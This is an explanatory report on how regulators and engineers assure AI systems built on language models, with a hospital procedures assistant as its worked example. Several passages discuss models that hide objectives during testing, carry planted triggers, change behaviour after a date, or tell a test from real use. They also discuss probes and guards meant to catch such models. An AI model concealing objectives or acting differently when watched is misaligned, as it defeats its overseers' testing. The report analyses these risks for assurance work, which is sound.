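The industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* lists ED-324, the European name for ARP6983, as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting reports, including one on the gaps for reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027. The standard's first edition covers only supervised learning, so it will not give manufacturers a ready method for putting a language model in a cockpit. A manufacturer would have to agree on a method with the regulator, as Collins Aerospace did for its small network.

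### Banks

Bank regulators were supervising models long before language models existed. They were mainly concerned with calculations, such as estimates of how many borrowers will default. In 2011, US regulators advised banks to keep a list of their models, document each one well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand, and have it tested by people who did not build it.

On 17 April 2026, US agencies issued new guidance on model risk that reportedly excludes generative AI. If so, the guidance covers a bank's estimates of borrower default but not BankGPT, even though a BankGPT answer could also cost a customer a lot of money. The bank must still follow other laws, such as consumer protection laws, but these do not specify how to validate a language model.

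The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority defines models broadly enough to include qualitative inputs and outputs in its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024. A system that turns a customer's question into written advice can therefore count as a model. The regulator expects banks to rank their models by risk and have each one independently validated. A bank that buys a model should satisfy itself that the validation meets the bank's own standards, which is difficult if the developer keeps the training data and test details secret.

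IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, added a supervisory toolkit for AI in 2026. IOSCO has no direct power over firms, so its members have to put its advice into practice.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device mainly from its intended use. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors is not a medical device. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software. Transparency can therefore determine whether the FDA regulates a product.

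A language model that recommends a drug and quotes a clinical guideline might appear to meet this condition. The doctor can check whether the guideline supports the drug, even though the quoted passage may not have led the model to recommend it. An accurate quotation could be enough if the law requires only a basis that the doctor can review, but current methods cannot reliably provide the model's actual reasons if the law requires those.

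When a generative system does count as a device, its manufacturer may not control the model on which it depends, a problem the FDA's outside advisers discussed in November 2024. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes, how it will test them and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The AI Act similarly requires providers to document planned changes.

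Such a plan works well for a company that intends to retrain its own model on scans from more hospitals. It works less well when a supplier replaces a language model with a version that did not exist when the manufacturer wrote the plan, because the manufacturer could set the tests and pass marks in advance but not describe the change.

### Audit laws and certificates

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, though a legal requirement does not by itself make an auditor independent. California's registry of AI auditors, created in 2026, can help customers find out who an auditor is, but not how much of the model the auditor saw.

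The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment but not a penalty.

A hospital choosing a supplier is more likely to come across a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company earns one by showing an outside auditor that it sets policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. Both standards concern the management system, not the model's outputs, so a certified company could have an excellent procedure for investigating omitted allergies while its model still omits one in every 50.

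### What each regime makes checkable

| Regime | What someone can check | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider's test reports, data records and instructions, and the events the system logs | Uses outside the high-risk category, and how the model produced an output |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer's account of training and testing, if an authority requests it | Whether the model suits a particular hospital or bank |
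| EASA's proposed rules | The data, training and performance of simpler learning systems | Generative AI, until EASA extends the framework |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | How banks validate conventional models | Generative AI, according to reports |
| UK SS1/23 | Whether a bank lists, ranks and independently validates its models | Training details that a supplier withholds |
| FDA rules | Evidence that a device is safe and effective for its intended use, and changes planned in advance | Software that does not count as a device |
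| Illinois SB 315 | The matters covered by the yearly audit | Changes made after the audit, and individual outputs |
| White House accord | What the companies choose to show their auditors | Anything they withhold |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | Whether a company follows its management process, and whether the certifier is competent | Whether the model's outputs are correct |

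## Whether outputs can be assured without understanding the model

A hospital that has every document the law requires must still decide whether those documents justify relying on a particular system. Engineers set out the reasons for such a decision in an assurance case, which *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about the system is true. Writing an assurance case for a system that uses a language model shows which steps in the argument depend on beliefs about what happens inside the model.

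### An assurance case for a procedures assistant

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer nurses' questions about its 300 written procedures, which cover matters such as how long a unit of blood may stay out of the refrigerator. Software retrieves the most relevant passages, and the model writes an answer that quotes the sentence it relies on. Ordinary software then checks that the quoted sentence appears word for word in the current procedure.

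The case starts with the claim that when nurses ask about matters the procedures cover, fewer than 1 in 500 answers contain a mistake that could harm a patient. The argument divides this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists the design, the development process, earlier experience, testing and formal analysis as possible sources of evidence.

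| Step | Evidence | Belief about the model's inner workings |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The procedures are correct and current | Signed approvals and review dates | None |
| 2. The software retrieves the right passage | 3,000 questions with known passages, no failures | The network that compares passages handles new questions like the tested ones |
| 3. The quoted sentence is genuine | Ordinary software compares the text | None |
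| 4. The answer agrees with the passage | 3,000 answers marked by senior nurses, no failures | The model handles new questions like the tested ones |
| 5. The model behaves in use as it did in the tests | The supplier's statement and a silent trial on live questions | The model has no hidden trigger and does not react to signs of a test |
| 6. The configuration in use is the tested one | A pinned version and the audit trail | None, though the hospital has to trust the supplier |

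By the rule of three, steps 2 and 4 each fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions, so together they fail on fewer than 1 in 500. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so confidence in the combined limit could be as low as 90%.

Steps 2 and 4 require no assumptions about how the model works internally if the test questions are a random sample of those nurses will ask. The hospital can then rely on statistics, as a pollster does without knowing how voters make up their minds. It does need such assumptions when a new ward opens and its nurses ask about different things. Step 5 is harder because a model that changed its behaviour after a certain date would pass every test before that date, including the silent trial.

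Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be. This requires evidence that the list of smaller claims is complete. The hospital's list is incomplete because the nurse's screen could cut off the last line of a correct answer, "unless the patient is a child", so the hospital has to add a claim about the display.

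The case also assumes that nurses ask only about matters the procedures cover. Suppose the log shows a question about a new infusion pump that has no procedure. The model answered from its training and quoted a genuine but irrelevant sentence, which passed the check in step 3. Engineers call this a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a step or an assumption. The hospital could block such questions or test how the assistant handles them. If it does neither, the claim doesn't cover all the questions nurses ask.

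Ideally, the model's supplier would provide its own assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how a manufacturer can build its case from those of its suppliers by matching what each component guarantees with what the others assume. An assumption that no other component can satisfy becomes a restriction on use. For example, if the supplier guarantees the model only in English, the hospital has to prevent its use in other languages.

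### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would rather not rely on beliefs about unexplained models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes an interpretable model, which people can follow directly, from a black box that comes with a separate explanation. The explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because if it did, people would not need the black box. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which.

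An explanation can also predict the right output for the wrong reason. US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that includes race can produce similar scores even if COMPAS does not use it.

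Her alternative is a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistyped 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error.

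Rudin suggests barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version of this rule would only require companies to report how well interpretable models performed.

Most of her evidence concerns data that fit in a table with meaningful columns. No short list of rules can write a discharge summary, so even her stricter rule would allow a language model for that task. The rule could still stop a bank from using one to decide on loans if a simple scoring table did as well. The hospital might also discover that nurses find the right procedure just as often with a good index. Her argument is a strong reason to ask whether a task needs a language model, but it does not show that the model's outputs cannot be assured when the task does need one.

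COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could interpret COMPAS if the company published it. Publishing a language model's weights would not make the model interpretable.

### Claims about what a model would never do

In a position paper from May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, concentrate on claims like step 5. Their argument has roughly these premises:

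1. Laws and official guidance increasingly call for evidence that advanced models have no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and have limited ability to cause a catastrophe.
2. Developers support these claims mainly with behavioural evidence, such as test scores and attempts to provoke bad behaviour.
3. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none.
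4. Evidence that would look the same whether or not a claim is true cannot verify the claim.

Behavioural evidence therefore cannot verify the absence of a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu call assurance "fragile" when outsiders cannot reproduce the check or when the evidence does not justify inferring the claim from the result. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often enough for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular ability.

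The third premise is strictly true only if the model conceals its objective perfectly. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the model would conceal it perfectly, 3,000 clean tests leave the chance at 1%. If the model would reveal it in one test in 1,000 on average, it would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time, so passing them lowers the chance to about 0.05%. Nobody knows how well a given model would conceal an objective, so the auditor cannot tell whether the clean tests should lower her estimate a lot or not at all.

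The first premise is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, but checked only four against the primary text. They say California's SB 53 explicitly requires developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risks. They add the absence of hidden objectives themselves, because they think the report would mean little without it. They also concede that many of these instruments deliberately require a documented process instead of proof about the model. A developer could therefore comply without claiming that its model has no hidden objective. The rest of the argument still applies to anyone who does make that claim, including the hospital in step 5.

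Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of internal evidence, which an outside verifier would reproduce on secure hardware. The first is a probe of the model's internal state. The second is activation patching, in which researchers replace part of that state with the state from another input to see which components matter. The third compares the model before and after safety training. The verifier would publish the result even if the evidence failed to hold up. They consider probes and small-scale patching practical for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but do not yet consider the full set of checks practical for the largest models.

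Probes have detected deception well in some experiments. In one that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, that would still mean about ten false alarms for each deceptive answer caught. A probe may also miss a kind of deception that its training examples did not include.

The proposal also has a gap where the argument is strongest, on claims such as "the model has no hidden objective". The verifier has to be able to test a claim on a set of examples, as with "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", and it is hard to see how a claim about hidden objectives could be tested this way. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that internal evidence could prove as fragile as behavioural evidence, and call this the strongest objection to their plan. If the trial fails, they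 want governments to ask developers for narrower claims.

### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

Doctors routinely rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still do not know why lithium stabilises mood. The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors could rely on unexplained AI too. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* presents this argument as the best objection to its view that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI.

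London thinks careful testing is often a better guide than theory. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If an explainable test detects 90% of 1,000 cancers and an opaque one detects 95%, choosing the explainable test means missing 50 more. For this reason London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may reasonably prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one. Their preference matters because an accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it, but the preference does not make up for the missed cancers.

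The two sides disagree about the lesson of a well-known case in which a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who could go home would have endangered them. Supporters of interpretable models point out that people can spot such a pattern by reading the model. London replies that the network made the prediction its data could support, and that hospitals should use a model only for the decision on which they have tested it. A trial of sending patients home would also have exposed the problem, but patients might have died.

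*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on this dispute and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Critics of comparing models with drugs say that trial results carry over to other hospitals better for drugs than for models. In Thailand, a model that had outperformed specialists during development could not grade many of the eye photographs taken in a hospital because the lighting was poor. *Stop comparing spells* adds that a black box can fail in a new population without anyone noticing until it has done harm.

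Blackman and Veerapen answer that open records of how developers trained and tested the model can reveal such weaknesses. A doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data, as she would with participants in a drug trial. They also note that a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong answer. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* instead makes a comparison with X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because somebody has to know how they can fail. Knowing how a model can fail need not mean understanding every weight. For example, a nurse who knows that the assistant tends to overlook exceptions in footnotes can check the footnotes.

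Another difference is that aspirin sold today contains the same compound as the aspirin tested in the trials, while a supplier can replace a language model between two shifts. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to AI systems can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. But a hospital can deal with much of this problem by pinning the model version and repeating the tests after each change, so the risk of such changes is a better argument for keeping records than for understanding the model.

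Rare and concealed behaviour is the greater difficulty. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, which is why regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Hospitals can monitor models in the same way but, unlike drugs, some models can often distinguish a test from real use. London's argument therefore works well for a fixed model's average accuracy on a task where doctors have tested it, but much less well for step 5.

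### Guarding a model instead of understanding it

Engineers can also design a system to depend less on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, agree that testing is not enough and that engineers have to know how a system works and fails, but they apply this to the whole system. They would treat the model as an untrusted black box and have other components check or restrict it while it runs. They call this the safe use of AI, as opposed to "safe AI".

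The hospital could take this approach by displaying only passages from the approved procedures instead of the model's written answers. The model would choose the passages, and ordinary software would copy them onto the screen. The model could then no longer misstate how long blood may stay out of the refrigerator, whatever happened inside it. Step 4 would disappear from the case, but step 2 would remain because the model could still pick the wrong passage. Nurses would also lose answers that combine several procedures.

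Such guards are harder to build when people want text written by the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that checking a system built mainly on a language model will probably require more AI. They want checkers that differ from the system they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. The hospital would then need evidence about the checker, because it could make the same mistakes as the model. Bloomfield and Rushby also concede that even defining a correct result is difficult for general assistants that write text and code and operate computers.

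Guards can also fail, as OpenAI's isolation of its models did before the attack on Hugging Face. Seth and Sankarapu point out that this approach limits risk only while the protections work. It can still be the better choice, because engineers can inspect a guard made of ordinary software in ways they cannot yet inspect the model.

### Relying on the development record

Others would accept a model nobody fully understands if outsiders could examine how its developer made it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see training processes, records of management decisions and how the company allocates its computing power. For the procedures assistant, such access could reveal that graders had rewarded confident answers during training. The auditor would then know to test the assistant on questions that no procedure covers. She could also find out who was able to alter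 the training data, which would help her judge whether somebody might have planted a trigger.

Aircraft makers rely heavily on development records, but each stage of development also produces something a reviewer can read, such as a requirement or a function in the code. Training a model produces weights, which a reviewer can't read in the same way. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so following a rigorous method does not adequately rule out failures. A developer could select its data carefully, document every decision and still end up with a model that ignores footnotes. The records would not mention the fault because nobody at the company knew about it.

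The auditor also has to trust the records. Until the highest AI Assurance Level becomes feasible, she cannot rule out serious deception by the company.

Even honest records can give false comfort if nobody has thought them through. Bloomfield (2026) warns in *Understanding* that assurance work is drifting towards producing documents, and that AI tools can now write coherent ones faster than people can absorb them. He cites research showing that people overestimate how well they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. He proposes that everyone with a role in a decision state what they understand about the system, so that others can challenge it. For example, the manager who approves the procedures assistant might have to explain what happens when two procedures conflict. If she couldn't, that would be a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the assurance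 case.

Bloomfield does not expect complete understanding. Engineers work with simplified accounts that are "true enough" for their purpose, and "the model sometimes overlooks footnotes" could be one of them. Such an account requires less understanding than tracing an answer through the weights, and testing and experience can often provide it.

### The evidence each claim needs

"The assistant is safe" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

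| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Is insight into the model's inner workings needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a stated use is low | Marked answers to a random sample of real questions, in the configuration used | No |
| Failures are rarer than a stated limit | Very large samples, or output checks that miss errors at a known rate | No, but it can help testers find failures |
| The model has no hidden behaviour | Tests, training records and internal evidence, none of them conclusive | Yes, and more than present methods can give |
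| A particular cause led to this output | The audit trail, and repeated runs with one input changed | Only to explain the mechanism inside the model |
| The developer followed a stated process | Records, interviews and inspections | No |

It is much easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. One working computer virus proves that a model can write viruses, but a tester who fails a thousand times to get one may just have used poor prompts.

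Some causes of an output lie in the model's input and can be found without looking inside the model. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong time limit for blood, and the log shows that it received both the current procedure and an old one. The hospital runs the question 100 times with the old procedure and 100 times without it, and gets the wrong answer 90 times with it and twice without it. That is good evidence that the old procedure caused the error, and removing it is an obvious remedy, although the hospital still does not know why the model used the old version instead of the current one.

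A hospital can sometimes replace a claim that requires understanding the model with one that does not. For example, it cannot show that no question would make an assistant with access to patients' records reveal a diagnosis, but it can deny the assistant that access and forbid nurses to type in names or case details. An engineer can verify the first restriction by checking the system's permissions, while the second depends on whether nurses comply. The hospital cannot deny access to a model that drafts discharge summaries, because that model has to read the records.
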